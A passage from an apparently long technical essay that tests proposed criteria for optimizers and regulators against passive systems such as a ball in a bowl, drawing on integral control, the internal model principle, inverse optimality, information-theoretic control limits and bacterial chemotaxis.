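When the steady 2 N wind begins, the ball moves out and then returns to its starting point. The wind does no net work, because its force is constant and the ball's net displacement is zero. The bowl also stores no more energy than it did at the start, so the motor must have supplied the 1 J that friction turned into heat. When the wind stops, the ball makes a similar trip to the other side and back, and the motor has to supply another joule. In the bowl without the motor, all the heat came from the wind.

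The motor may merely be releasing energy that it received earlier. To rule this out, consider the integral term alone, a device that pushes with 2 N for every metre-second in its running total. Start with the total at zero and take the device's moving end round this cycle by hand:

| Step | Running total afterwards (m·s) | Force afterwards | Work extracted (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at +0.1 m for 10 s | 1 | 2 N to the left | 0 |
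| Move quickly to −0.1 m | 1 | 2 N to the left | 0.4 |
| Hold at −0.1 m for 10 s | 0 | none | 0 |
| Move quickly back to +0.1 m | 0 | none | 0 |

On the way left, the device pushes with 2 N in the direction of motion over 0.2 m, which delivers 0.4 J. On the way back it doesn't push. The position and the running total end where they began, so the cycle can repeat indefinitely and deliver 0.4 J each time.

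Willems proves in *Dissipative Systems* that this kind of test is decisive if every state is reachable from every other and the inputs and outputs determine the state. Such a system is dissipative exactly when, over every periodic motion, it takes in at least as much of the chosen supply as it gives back. With force times velocity as the supply, the integral term fails the test. Its available storage is infinite, so no finite battery could power it indefinitely.

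The regulated ball still yields energy when the bowl and the friction are included. If each move takes a second, friction dissipates 0.04 J per move, which leaves a yield of about a third of a joule per cycle. The negative friction kᵢ/ω² exceeds the real friction exactly when the frequency is below √2 (about 1.41) radians per second, so anyone who moves the ball back and forth more slowly than that gains energy from it.

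### Clamps, grooves and finite stiffness

Cancelling a disturbance completely doesn't always require a power supply. A clamp that grips the ball at the bottom of the bowl completely cancels both a steady wind and every gust, and like the table under the book, it uses no energy.

The energy account shows how special this exception is. Suppose a passive system is at rest with no stored energy when a steady force starts to act on some point of it, and the point ends up exactly where it began. The force has done no net work, so friction had no energy to dissipate. If friction acts whenever the point moves, the point can't have moved at all. Such a system therefore either keeps some offset under a new steady force or never moves.

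Willems' lecture gives a sharper result for linear devices that meet their surroundings at a single port. If such a device is passive, it either has finite stiffness against a steady force or is a rigid constraint. Engineers describe the device by its impedance, the ratio of force to velocity, written as a function of a variable s that stands for differentiation with respect to time. Friction has the impedance c, a mass has ms and a spring has k/s. As s approaches zero, a passive device's impedance can grow no faster than a positive constant divided by s, and that constant is the device's stiffness against a steady force. Integral action has the impedance kᵢ/s², which grows too fast for a passive device. The limit doesn't apply to a rigid clamp, which has no impedance because its velocity is always zero.

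A nonlinear device can combine the two. If the 1 kg ball sits at the bottom of a V-shaped groove whose sides slope at 45°, a horizontal wind of less than 9.8 N doesn't move it. The ball touches both sides, which push back with whatever force is needed to hold it there, as a clamp would. If somebody knocks it up the side, it rolls back to the exact bottom while the wind is still blowing.

The groove is a problem for the proposed criterion because it removes the whole effect of a moderate steady wind, yet it is as passive as the round bowl. Its wide basin of attraction also makes it more than a clamp. A defender of the criterion could require the ball to move in the wind and then return. That would exclude the groove, but it would make a regulator's temporary failure part of the definition of regulation.

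### The internal model principle

The integral term works because it can keep producing a constant force after the error is gone. The internal model principle generalizes this. Roughly, a system that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain an internal model, a part whose dynamics can generate every disturbance in the class. The running total is such a model for constant disturbances, because a constant satisfies w' = 0 and, when x = 0, the running total satisfies the same equation, z' = 0.

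Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham gave the best-known version in 1976, for linear systems already divided into a controller and a plant (the thing it controls). They assume that the error still goes to zero when the plant changes but the controller doesn't. Sontag explains in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* why the principle needs some extra assumption of this kind. A system whose output is zero whatever the input, such as the clamp, contains no part that generates the inputs.

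Sontag's 2003 theorem needs neither the division into plant and controller nor the assumption about changes in the plant. It applies to smooth systems, including nonlinear ones, in which the disturbance enters linearly. For every starting state and every disturbance in the class, the state must stay bounded and the output, the variable that the system regulates, must go to zero. The disturbances must come from a separate process, the exosystem, that keeps returning close to any state it has been in, so that they don't die out. The central assumption, signal detection, is that a sudden change in the disturbance shows up in the output or one of its derivatives. The theorem also requires two technical conditions that linear systems meet automatically.

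The theorem lets one rewrite the system's equations as two parts, one of which receives only the output and can generate every disturbance in the class when the output is zero. The theorem doesn't apply to the groove because the groove isn't smooth and because, when the ball is at the bottom, a change in the wind from 2 N to 3 N doesn't affect the ball's position.

In the linear case the proof is short algebra. The ball with integral action, starting from rest, responds to a force according to

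x = s d / (s³ + s² + 4s + 2)

The factor s in the numerator differentiates the force, which is why a constant force has no lasting effect. Dividing the denominator by this factor gives

(s² + s + 4) x = d − (2/s) x

The left side describes the ball in its bowl. The factor s now appears in the denominator of the feedback term 2/s, where it means integration. The integral term, with its gain of 2, therefore follows from the ball's response alone. Sontag shows that the same happens for any disturbances that a linear differential equation generates and that don't die away. The factor that makes the response to them vanish reappears in the feedback as a generator of those disturbances.

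He calls the principle a "mold" for theorems, whose content depends on the technical conditions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine these conditions for a general version that Hepburn and Wonham developed. They work with time in discrete steps and define a model as a map from the states of one system onto the states of a simpler one. Letting the first system take a step and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then letting the second system take a step.

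The argument has four assumptions. The first is that an environment that nothing influences acts on a plant, while the plant and a controller act on each other. The second is that the whole system reaches a set of target states from any starting state and stays there. The third is that, once the system is there, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. These three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and itself. The conclusion that it models the environment alone requires the fourth assumption, that the whole system can settle in exactly one state for each state of the environment.

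Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. It holds for the ball with a single integral term because a wind of F newtons corresponds to exactly one running total, F/2. If two motors share the work, each with its own sensor and half the gain, their totals must add up to F, but how they divide it depends on where each total started. The fourth assumption then fails because the wind no longer determines the controller's state, even though the motors cancel the wind as well as before.

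The third assumption is also restrictive. As Baltieri and colleagues point out, a controller that keeps a noisy system within some margin of its target must keep reacting to the noise. The regulated ball in a gusting wind is an example. The internal model principle therefore covers disturbances that follow a rule exactly, while ISS covers every bounded disturbance but guarantees only a bounded error.

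Their main result connects these models to Bayesian filtering, in which a reasoner keeps updating beliefs about a changing hidden state. Each controller state corresponds to the set of hidden states that the map sends to it, which can be treated as a belief. For the ball, a settled running total of 1 metre-second would be the belief that the wind is 2 N. They call this a simplistic form of filtering, because the belief changes in step with the hidden state but observations don't affect it. The map is also part of an outside description of the system, so its existence doesn't show that the controller represents anything to itself.

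### The bowl as a regulator of velocity

Applied to the ball without the motor, the same algebra gives a surprising result. Take the velocity as the output instead of the position. Then

v = s d / (s² + s + 4)

and division by s gives

(s + 1) v = d − (4/s) v

The feedback term 4/s represents the bowl's restoring force, −4x. Position is the integral of velocity, so this force is integral action on velocity with a gain of 4. The bowl therefore cancels constant forces perfectly if the regulated variable is velocity. In a steady wind of any strength the ball eventually stops, whereas on a flat table with the same friction it would drift at F/c.

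The bowl also contains an internal model of constant forces in Sontag's sense. The ball's resting position shows the strength of a steady wind, just as the stretch of a spring balance shows a weight. The fourth assumption of Baltieri and colleagues holds too, since each wind has exactly one resting position. So having an internal model doesn't distinguish the motor from the bowl, which cancels the wind in one variable even though it yields to it in another.

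Flint's definition fixes the regulated variable first when the target is a position, and the bowl then fails, as the criterion requires. But the observer chooses that variable, because the physics of the bowl doesn't favour position over velocity. If any variable may be chosen, including velocity, then every system that comes to rest in a steady wind counts as cancelling it.

### A passive device that cancels a vibration

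Fixing the variable doesn't exclude every passive system. Suppose the disturbance is a sinusoidal force of 1 N at 2 radians per second, the natural frequency of the ball in the bowl. The ball then swings 0.5 m to either side. We can attach a second mass of 0.5 kg to the ball through a spring of 2 N/m, with no friction of its own. This attachment, which engineers call a tuned absorber, has a natural frequency of √(2/0.5), also 2 radians per second.

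Once the motion has settled, the ball doesn't move. The small mass swings 0.5 m to either side, and its spring pulls on the ball with a force of 1 N that is always opposite to the disturbance. The absorber has no sensor, motor or battery. Because the ball is at rest, the disturbance does no work on it and friction removes no energy. The absorber keeps swinging with the 0.25 J it took from the disturbance in the first few seconds.

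The internal model principle holds here as well. The complete system obeys

(s² + s + 6) x = d + 8x/(s² + 4)

where the factor s² + 4 belongs to an oscillator at 2 radians per second, which can generate every sinusoid of that frequency. The absorber is an internal model of the vibration, made of a mass and a spring.

Passivity prevented the bowl from cancelling a steady force, but it doesn't prevent a device from cancelling a vibration. A passive device can have unlimited impedance at a nonzero frequency, so it can bring an object's velocity at that frequency to zero, which also stops its position from oscillating at that frequency. Under a steady force, a spring brings the velocity to zero but leaves the position offset. Removing the offset takes one more integration, which no passive device can supply. The second criterion therefore excludes passive systems, other than rigid constraints,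 when a steady force acts on a position, but it doesn't exclude them in general.

The absorber works only over a narrow range of frequencies, though. At 2.1 radians per second, it leaves a swing of about 5 cm. At 1.41 radians per second, it increases the ball's swing from 0.41 m to 0.71 m. In a steady wind, it does not change the offset. One might therefore accept cancellation as evidence of regulation only when it works against many different disturbances.

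That would count against most regulators too. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) point out that integral action is an exception, because its model of constant signals, w' = 0, has no parameters to calibrate. An oscillator has to match the disturbance's frequency exactly, and more complicated disturbances have more parameters to match. In simulations in *Event disturbance rejection* (2025), a small mismatch between an internal model and the disturbance left an error that didn't die away. A controller can adjust its model as it runs, but Sepulchre and colleagues argue from the history of the field that such adaptation reduces robustness.

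Sepulchre and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, in which a regulator might get only discrete events right, such as a neuron's spikes, and ignore the exact signal between them. A neuron's voltage varies from one trial to the next, but with a suitable fluctuating input its spikes occur at nearly the same times. In *Event disturbance rejection*, errors in the model's parameters left the pattern of spikes unchanged. Sepulchre and colleagues acknowledge that no theory of event regulation exists yet.

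### Bacteria that adapt to their surroundings

The standard biological example of integral action is chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria such as *Escherichia coli* towards substances that attract them. Receptors on the cell's surface bind the attractant and change the activity of enzymes that control the cell's swimming motors. When the concentration of attractant jumps, this activity changes at once. It then returns to nearly its old level even though the new concentration persists, a process biologists call adaptation.

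The cell does it by attaching small chemical tags, methyl groups, to its receptors. In a model due to Barkai and Leibler, one enzyme adds methyl groups regardless of whether a receptor is active, and another removes them only from active receptors. If a is the activity, the methylation level M changes as

M' = r − ba

for two positive constants r and b. This is the same as −b(a − r/b), so M accumulates the difference between the activity and a fixed level r/b. It stops changing only when the activity is back at that level, and the concentration of attractant doesn't appear in the equation.

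Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified this mechanism as integral feedback. That explained why, as Barkai, Leibler and colleagues had found in theory and experiment, precise adaptation persists despite dramatic changes in the amounts and reaction rates of the proteins involved. The ball's zero offset also does not depend on k or c. Sontag checks a related model in which the integrator is the total concentration of bound and unbound receptors, which changes at a rate equal to the error in activity. His signal-detection condition holds there unless the rate constants happen to satisfy one particular relation.

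Integration in a cell depends on chemistry that is only approximately right. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* explains that the molecule that stores the error usually has to break down at a rate that doesn't depend on its amount, or the stored total leaks. If the ball's running total lost 1% of its value per second, a 2 N wind would leave an offset of about 1 cm. A passive bowl with a stiffness of 204 N/m would leave the same offset, so distinguishing the leaky regulator from a steep bowl would take more than measuring the offset, but an energy-extraction cycle would still work. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* accordingly describes the adapted activity as independent of the signal except for a small error.

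Like the ball's motor, the bacterium's integrator consumes energy. *Energy dissipation in an adaptive molecular circuit* (2015) explains why in chemical terms. In integral feedback, the output and the integrating molecule affect each other in different ways. This asymmetry can't exist at thermal equilibrium, so the cell has to keep driving the reactions.

In 2012 Lan, Sartori and colleagues proposed a formula for the cost. In their model, the rate of energy dissipation is proportional to

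ω ln(ε₀/ε)

where ω is the speed of adaptation, ε is the remaining error and ε₀ is a constant. Adapting twice as fast costs twice as much, and each tenfold reduction in the error adds the same amount to the cost. An error of exactly zero would require unlimited dissipation. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017), a review, presents the relation as a trade-off between energy, speed and accuracy.

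Later work limits the relation. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) argues that the factor of proportionality varies, and gives an example with different noise levels in which dissipation and feedback quality show no general correlation. *Sensory adaptation in a continuum model of bacterial chemotaxis* (2024) studies what happens when a strong stimulus drives the internal variables to their physical limits, much as a strong wind drives the ball's motor to its maximum force. The cell then adapts less accurately and dissipates less, and the error depends linearly rather than logarithmically on the dissipation. So a cell needs some dissipation for integral feedback, but the amount it dissipates isn't a reliable measure of how well it cancels a disturbance.

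Sontag also notes that a car's suspension would ideally keep passengers from noticing a bump, whereas a cell often has to notice a change before it returns to its default state. By cancelling the effect of the attractant already around it, the bacterium stays sensitive to the next change. It doesn't hold the attractant at a constant level, and swimming towards a richer source increases the signal whose effect its methylation system cancels. Perfect adaptation thus identifies an enzyme's activity as a variable that the cell regulates, but nobody would call keeping that activity constant the goal of its swimming.

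## Whether there is a regulator apart from the thing regulated

The bacterium adapts using particular enzymes, the cistern refills using a float and a valve, and a sensor and a motor hold the ball near its mark on the flat table. Each of these systems has an identifiable part that does the regulating, whereas the ball in the bowl involves only a ball, a curved surface and some friction. So perhaps an optimizer must contain a regulator distinct from what it regulates, a part that senses a variable and acts on it.

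This proposal fits ordinary judgement well. Under it, the float valve is a regulator wherever its energy comes from, and the candle flame is not, because it has no part that measures its height. But the proposal needs a test for whether a system contains such a part, and several natural tests either exclude the motor or also include friction.

### A motor that imitates a spring and a damper

Suppose that the 1 kg ball sits on a frictionless flat table. Sensors report its position and velocity to a motor, which pushes it with a force of −4x − v newtons. The ball then obeys

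m v' = −4x − v + d

which is the equation of the heavy ball in the standard bowl with the standard friction. Everything that followed from that equation, including input-to-state stability, passivity and the size of the errors, is therefore true here too.

In *Impedance Control*, a 1985 paper about robot arms, Hogan built a theory on this kind of equivalence. He postulated that no controller can make a machine's outward behaviour different from that of every purely physical system. An engineer can therefore represent the whole machine, including its software, as an arrangement of masses, springs, dampers and sources of motion. A footnote compares the postulate to Turing's test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by their written answers alone.

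Even the machine's target has a counterpart in the equivalent arrangement, which is the place where a spring would be slack. Hogan calls an arm's target its virtual position. The arm may be unable to reach that point, and Hogan describes it as "a convenient fiction" that sums up one effect of the commands.

Hogan also points out that a designer can get a desired stiffness from feedback or from the hardware, and suggests that apparently redundant muscles in primates may adjust a limb's stiffness without feedback. A hand that resists a push could be relying on reflexes or on muscles that are already tense, and the resistance alone wouldn't show which.

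Some controllers can be detected from how they behave. No passive device can imitate integral action on position, and *Interaction Stability*, a set of lecture slides by Hogan, shows that a machine with an integral controller can also become unstable when it is coupled to more mass. The ball with integral action settles only if kᵢ < ck/m, so with kᵢ = 2 its mass has to stay below 2 kg. If someone glues a 1.5 kg weight to the 1 kg ball, the swings grow, whereas the ball in the bowl settles with any weight attached. But Hogan's remedy is to make the machine behave like a passive system, which removes this sign of a controller. Even where the sign remains, it would only show that the machine has a power supply, and by Hogan's postulate some physical system with a power supply could behave in the same way.

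Real motors also respond late. Suppose the motor on the table acts on readings a hundredth of a second old. For slow motions this makes almost no difference, but if someone shakes the ball between roughly 25 and 75 cycles per second, the delayed force acts partly in the direction of motion and the motor supplies net energy, which a bowl never does. Yet a faster motor would regulate at least as well and be harder to detect, so the delay can't be what makes the motor a regulator.

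### Friction as optimal control

Perhaps the sign of a regulator is that its actions are the best available. In optimal control theory, one starts with a cost, usually a running total that penalizes both error and effort, and finds the control that minimizes it. Control theorists also study the inverse problem of finding a cost that a given control minimizes. If a system's behaviour minimizes a cost, one might conclude that something in the system is doing the minimizing.

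The friction on the ball is a good test case. Treat the ball in a frictionless bowl as the thing to be controlled, and the friction force as a control u that could have been anything:

m v' = −U'(x) + u

Let the cost be

J = ∫ (½cv² + u²/(2c)) dt

which penalizes both speed and force. Multiplying out the square shows that

½cv² + u²/(2c) = (u + cv)²/(2c) − uv

The product uv is the power that the control supplies, so it equals the rate of change of the ball's mechanical energy. If the ball ends up at rest at the bottom, the total of −uv is just the energy E₀ that it had at the start. Hence

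J = E₀ + ∫ (u + cv)²/(2c) dt

The remaining integral is never negative, and it is zero exactly when u = −cv. Viscous friction therefore minimizes this cost among all controls that bring the ball to rest at the bottom, and the minimum equals the initial energy. For a ball released from rest at 1 m in the standard bowl, that is 2 J.

With c = 1 in the cost, friction half as strong or twice as strong would give a cost of 2.5 J. Friction of 4 N·s/m, the weakest that stops the ball from overshooting, would give 4.25 J. The real friction of 1 N·s/m gives the lowest cost because the weights in the cost came from it. If the friction had been 4 N·s/m, the same method would have produced a cost for which 4 was best. The friction can also be nonlinear. If water drag resists the ball with a force of v² newtons, it minimizes the total of |v|³/3 + ⅔|u|^(3/2), and the least cost is again the initial energy.

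In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked which linear feedback laws are optimal for some quadratic cost function, one that adds up squares of the state and the control with no negative weight on the state. With a single control force, an optimal law must not amplify a disturbance that enters alongside that force, at any frequency. Friction on the ball in the bowl meets this condition whatever its strength.

The motor on the flat table fails the test, although the ball moves in the same way. If both −4x and −v count as control, the condition becomes c² ≥ 2km, which doesn't hold because c² is 1 and 2km is 8. The motor's law minimizes the total of 16x² − 7v² + u² among controls that bring the ball to rest, but the −7v² term lowers the cost when the ball moves. So whether the same motion counts as optimal depends on which forces we call the control. If any cost is allowed, every law passes. For example,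 the cost (u + 4x + v)² is zero whenever the motor follows its law and positive otherwise.

Peter Moylan and Brian Anderson took up the question for nonlinear systems in 1973. Their condition is again a dissipation inequality, so passivity helps to produce optimality. Miroslav Krstić and Zhong-Hua Li added disturbances in 1998. *Constrained Input-to-State Stability of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2005) extends Krstić and Li's approach to systems whose error stays bounded as long as the disturbance stays below some threshold. If some control law can give a system this property, then some law also minimizes a worst-case cost function, in which an opponent chooses the disturbance and is penalized for its size. Chen and colleagues construct that cost function afterwards, from a Lyapunov function and the system's equations.

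Friction also solves a problem of this kind. With m = c = 1, let the cost be the ball's final energy plus the integral over time of ¼v² + ½u² − d², where the control u minimizes the cost and the wind d maximizes it. The optimal control is u = −v, which is the friction force, and the optimal wind pushes in the direction of motion with half the strength of the friction. The value of the game is again the initial energy.

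Engineers have good reasons to want inverse optimality. For example, the control laws that Chen and colleagues construct still work when multiplied by any factor above one half. But inverse optimality is too weak as evidence of an optimizer, because friction is also inverse optimal for every bowl.

### Fixing the cost in advance

An obvious reply is that the cost function must be specified first, without deriving it from the dynamics. If the system then turns out to minimize it, the result can't be an artefact of the derivation.

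This requirement does not exclude every passive damper. Suppose an engineer decides in advance to minimize the total of ½v² + ½u², calculates that the best damper has c = 1 N·s/m, and fits one. The damper is optimal for a cost that nobody derived from it, but it is still a damper. If anything optimized here, it was the engineer's calculation. The requirement is also too strict, because few thermostats or animals exactly minimize any cost that someone wrote down beforehand.

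A harder test would be whether the control stays optimal for the same cost when circumstances change, as a real optimizer's should. The friction passes this test too, because the derivation used neither the ball's mass nor the shape of the bowl. If the ball becomes ten times heavier or the bowl gets steeper, −cv is still the best control for that cost. The friction would fail only if it had to adapt to a new cost, but that would test whether the target can change, not whether a separate part does the regulating.

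### Information and the entropy of the ball

A regulator is supposed to sense as well as act, so another approach is to measure what it learns. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), distinguish open-loop control, in which the controller acts without regard to the state of the system, from closed-loop control, in which it first gathers information about the state. Their main theorem limits the advantage of the second:

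ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

The left side is the drop in entropy, or uncertainty about the state, under closed-loop control. ΔH_open is the largest drop open-loop control can achieve, and I is the information the controller has gathered. Each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the one bit of uncertainty about the switch's state. With a perfect sensor, it can make sure that the switch is off. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, it gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of uncertainty.

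Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) applies the bound to a controller that reads an object's position through a noisy sensor and shifts the object back towards zero. Suppose the position has a typical spread of 1 m and the sensor a typical error of 0.5 m. A reading then carries 1.16 bits of information about the position. A controller that shifts the object by the full reading removes only 1 bit of uncertainty, because it passes the sensor's error on to the object. If it shifts the object by 80% of the reading, it removes the full 1.16 bits.

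Information matters even more when the system is unstable. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller that holds a chaotic process near a point from which it would otherwise move away. Nearby states drift apart at each step, so the sensor has to resolve differences smaller than the interval within which the controller must keep the state. For one of their target points, the resolution could be no coarser than two thirds of that interval. They simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each setting, and the results came close to this limit but none did better.

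In a damped system, by contrast, uncertainty can disappear without any information. If a spring always returned the switch to off, both starting states would lead to the same final state. The theorem counts such a drop in uncertainty as open-loop, and both papers note that controllers with dissipative actions of this kind need no information.

The ball's friction works the same way. The states the ball might be in form a patch in a plane, with position on one axis and velocity on the other. Its equations are x' = v and v' = −U'(x)/m − (c/m)v. The fractional growth rate of the patch's area is the derivative of x' with respect to x, which is zero, plus the derivative of v' with respect to v, which is −c/m. The area therefore shrinks by a factor of e every m/c seconds, whatever the shape of the bowl. If all states in the patch are equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of the area, so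 it falls at c/m nats per second (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the standard ball this is 1 nat per second, and after five seconds the patch has less than 1% of its original area. The entropy stops falling only when the patch is as small as thermal jitter allows.

Whether this is closed-loop control depends on the bookkeeping:

| Friction counted as part of | Possible drop without information | Least information the controller needs |
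|---|---|---|
| the ball and bowl | 1 nat per second | none |
| the controller | none | 1 nat per second |

If we count friction as part of the ball and bowl, a controller has nothing to do. If we count it as part of the controller, the controlled system is a ball in a frictionless bowl, and a force that doesn't depend on the ball's state can't change the area of the patch. The whole drop in area must then come from the force's dependence on velocity, so friction acts as both sensor and actuator, and the theorem requires information at a rate of at least 1 nat per second.

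Touchette and Lloyd give a hand brake as an example of open-loop control, since it acts independently of the state of the car. The lever does stay where the driver left it, but the direction of the braking force depends on which way the car is rolling, because the force opposes the motion. The theorem holds whether the controller is taken to be the lever or the force. It can be used to work out how much information a controller must gather once someone has specified what the controller is, but not to find out whether there is one.

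### Models that an observer attributes

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Even if every regulator must contain a model, checking for one may not distinguish regulators from passive systems, because a bowl or a tuned absorber can contain a model in the sense of the internal model principle. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that Conant and Ashby proved their claim only for regulators that aren't needlessly complex, and prove a version that also covers the needlessly complex ones.

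Virgo and colleagues begin with an observer, who decides which part of the world to call the agent, which part to call its environment, and which joint states of the two are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good joint states that the combined system never leaves. The observer can then use R to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in a given state, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with it. As inputs arrive and the agent's state changes, these beliefs change as a consistent reasoner's could, except that the agent may forget things. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update in this way and according to which its goal is always met.

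The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. Its single belief therefore never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. They contrast it with a detective who eliminates suspects one by one and whose beliefs follow the evidence. They leave open how to measure cases between these two.

Their theorem is about discrete time steps, but the same construction works for the ball. Suppose the air is still and the good states are those in which the ball is within half a metre of the bottom. We can let R be all states in which the ball has at most half a joule of energy, since friction keeps it from ever gaining more. If the agent is the bowl, it has only one state, like a doorstop, and one belief, which is that the ball has no more than half a joule.

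If we replace the bowl with a spring of 4 N/m and treat the spring as the agent, with its stretch x as its state, the same R pairs each stretch with the speeds the ball can have, which are those up to √(1 − 4x²) m/s. R therefore assigns the slack spring the belief that the ball moves at 1 m/s or less. At a stretch of 0.4 m the limit falls to 0.6 m/s, and at 0.5 m the belief is that the ball has stopped. These beliefs vary with the agent's state, but the ball moves just as it did in the bowl. We have only moved x from the environment to the agent. R would assign the same beliefs to a motor that pushes with 4 N for every metre of its latest position reading.

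Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. They see a model as part of a stance that an observer may take towards a system, though they hold that the patterns that make the stance possible are real. They mention ways of limiting the observer's freedom, such as comparing all possible divisions into agent and environment, or looking to biology, where self-maintenance may be a more basic goal than others an observer could attribute. But as it stands, the theorem implies that the spring has a model whenever the motor does.

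### Testing for a controlled variable

Powers's test for the controlled variable doesn't start by dividing the system into controller and controlled. An experimenter picks a variable that the system might be controlling, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing resisted, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, the experimenter finds the action that opposes the disturbance and checks that control fails when the system can no longer sense the variable.

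*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) gives the theory behind the test. It measures control by the loop gain, which is the size of the effect that comes back round the loop when the sensed variable changes by one unit. If the feedback opposes changes and the loop gain is G, a disturbance that would have moved the variable by 1 unit moves it by 1/(1 + G). In the experiments Powers describes, people used a control stick to act on a bar of light that a computer was disturbing. Their loop gain was typically at least 30, so they cancelled about 97% of the disturbance.

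Powers also applies the analysis to an animal that presses a lever for food. Suppose it needs ten presses for each pellet and presses 20 times a minute to keep its supply at two pellets a minute. If the experimenter adds a free pellet every two minutes, the animal should slow to 15 presses a minute, and if the free food reaches two pellets a minute, it should stop. He reports that animals do stop when free food reaches the level they had been maintaining. The rate of food, rather than the rate of pressing, therefore looks like a controlled variable.

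But a spring can match these figures. Attaching a spring of 120 N/m between the ball and the bottom of the standard bowl reduces the offset in the 2 N wind from half a metre to 1.6 cm. The spring has a loop gain of 30, the same as Powers' subjects, and it opposes the wind with a force that rises and falls as the wind does.

Powers explains why observing the opposing action reveals so little about the system producing it, an effect he calls a behavioural illusion. When control is good, the action must cancel the disturbance, so the relation between the two reflects the surroundings and not the system. A bird with eyes fixed in its head turns its head as far as a passing bug moves across its view. The geometry of sight makes the match precise, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the bird's nervous system. Similarly, any device that holds the ball at rest on a flat table in a 2 N wind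 pushes back with 2 N.

The last step of the test does separate the motor from the spring. If someone disconnects the position sensor and feeds the motor a constant reading of 0.1 m, the motor keeps pushing the ball to the left with 0.4 N wherever the ball goes, so it still acts on the ball but no longer regulates its position. The spring has no reading to replace. If someone clamps it so that its length can't change, the ball can't move either. Making the bowl push with the same force everywhere would require a bowl with a different shape.

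The float valve passes this step too. Holding the float up by hand keeps the cistern empty even though the valve is undamaged. So a device can pass the test without electronics or a battery, but applying the test requires access to the inside of the device, as Hogan's postulate already implied.

### Barriers, counteraction and decoupling

Ashby drew a related distinction in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An organism can protect itself with a passive barrier, such as a tortoise's shell, which works without any information about the blow. It can also protect itself by skilled counteraction, like a fencer without armour, who has to see each thrust coming in order to parry it.

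The ball in the bowl is near neither of these extremes. Unlike a lid, which would keep the wind away from the ball, the bowl lets the wind move the ball and then pushes it back with a force that depends on how far it has gone. This resembles counteraction, but it is unclear what detects the displacement, so Ashby's contrast, which describes the clear cases well, doesn't settle this one.

Leonardo Bich, Matteo Mossio, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno give a more exact requirement in *Biological Regulation* (2016). They distinguish regulation from dynamic stability. In a dynamically stable network, a change in one process causes compensating changes in the others, and no part is dedicated to compensating. Regulation, in their account, needs a dedicated subsystem that responds to the perturbation and adjusts the other processes. This subsystem must be partly decoupled from the processes it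 adjusts, so that their flow of matter and energy doesn't simply determine what it does. Their examples are bacterial chemotaxis and the genetic switch that lets bacteria start digesting lactose.

Their account concerns living things, but the requirement also applies to the ball. The bowl and the friction are an example of dynamic stability. The motor with its sensor is decoupled, because the ball's position sets the force through a signal that one can change without moving the ball.

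A part can be physically separate from the thing it steadies without being a regulator. The tuned absorber that cancels a vibration is a separate mass, but it acts on the ball only through its spring, and the ball acts on it through the same spring with an equal force. There is no signal between them that someone could replace. By the standard of Bich and his co-authors, the absorber and the ball together are dynamically stable but contain no regulator.

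Decoupling comes in degrees, though, which is the main difficulty with using it as a dividing line. Making a slack spring of 4 N/m push with 2 N requires compressing it by half a metre, which takes half a joule, and the spring can then return no more than that. Lifting the cistern's float takes far less energy than the flow it shuts off would deliver, and an electronic sensor needs less still. One could rank devices by how much energy they control per joule of input, but no physical principle determines the value at which a coupled part becomes a regulator.

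A decoupled part also doesn't guarantee that the system settles anywhere. If someone swaps two wires, the motor drives the ball away from the mark. Its sensor and its action are as separate as before, and freezing the reading still stops it from responding to the ball. A separate regulator is therefore needed in addition to robust convergence and can't replace it.

Requiring a regulator apart from the thing regulated separates cases that Flint's definition treats alike. The program that finds the square root of two and the light ball in its bowl both perform gradient descent, but the program reads its estimate, calculates the slope and writes down a new estimate. Someone could interfere so that the slope calculation always received the number 1, whatever the estimate was. Each step would then add 0.2, and the estimate would go from 1 to 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and so on without stopping. No such interference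 is possible with the ball, because the bowl pushes on the ball itself and not on a record of where it is.

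## Getting round obstacles and changing the target

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo on his way to Juliet. Both move straight toward what attracts them. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and never move round its edge. Romeo, however, climbs a wall that blocks him or finds another way. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog under water. When an upturned jar blocks the way to the surface, the bubbles stay lodged beneath it, but the frog searches until it finds its way down and out under the rim.

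James argued that iron filings drawn to a magnet follow a fixed path and reach it only by luck, whereas Romeo can vary his path to a fixed end. He took this choice of means to a future end as the mark of a mind, but it also works as a criterion for optimizers: an optimizer would reach its target even when something blocks the usual route. Under a later proposal, a system is an optimizer to the extent that a small change can make it converge just as robustly to a different target, a property called retargetability.

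Physiologists of James's time had tried the obstacle test on animals. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, its right foot wipes the acid off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would only have moved the stump. James reported this argument without deciding whether it was sound. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* includes a similar rule from the biologist E. S. Russell, that the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it.

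### Defining a goal without a mind

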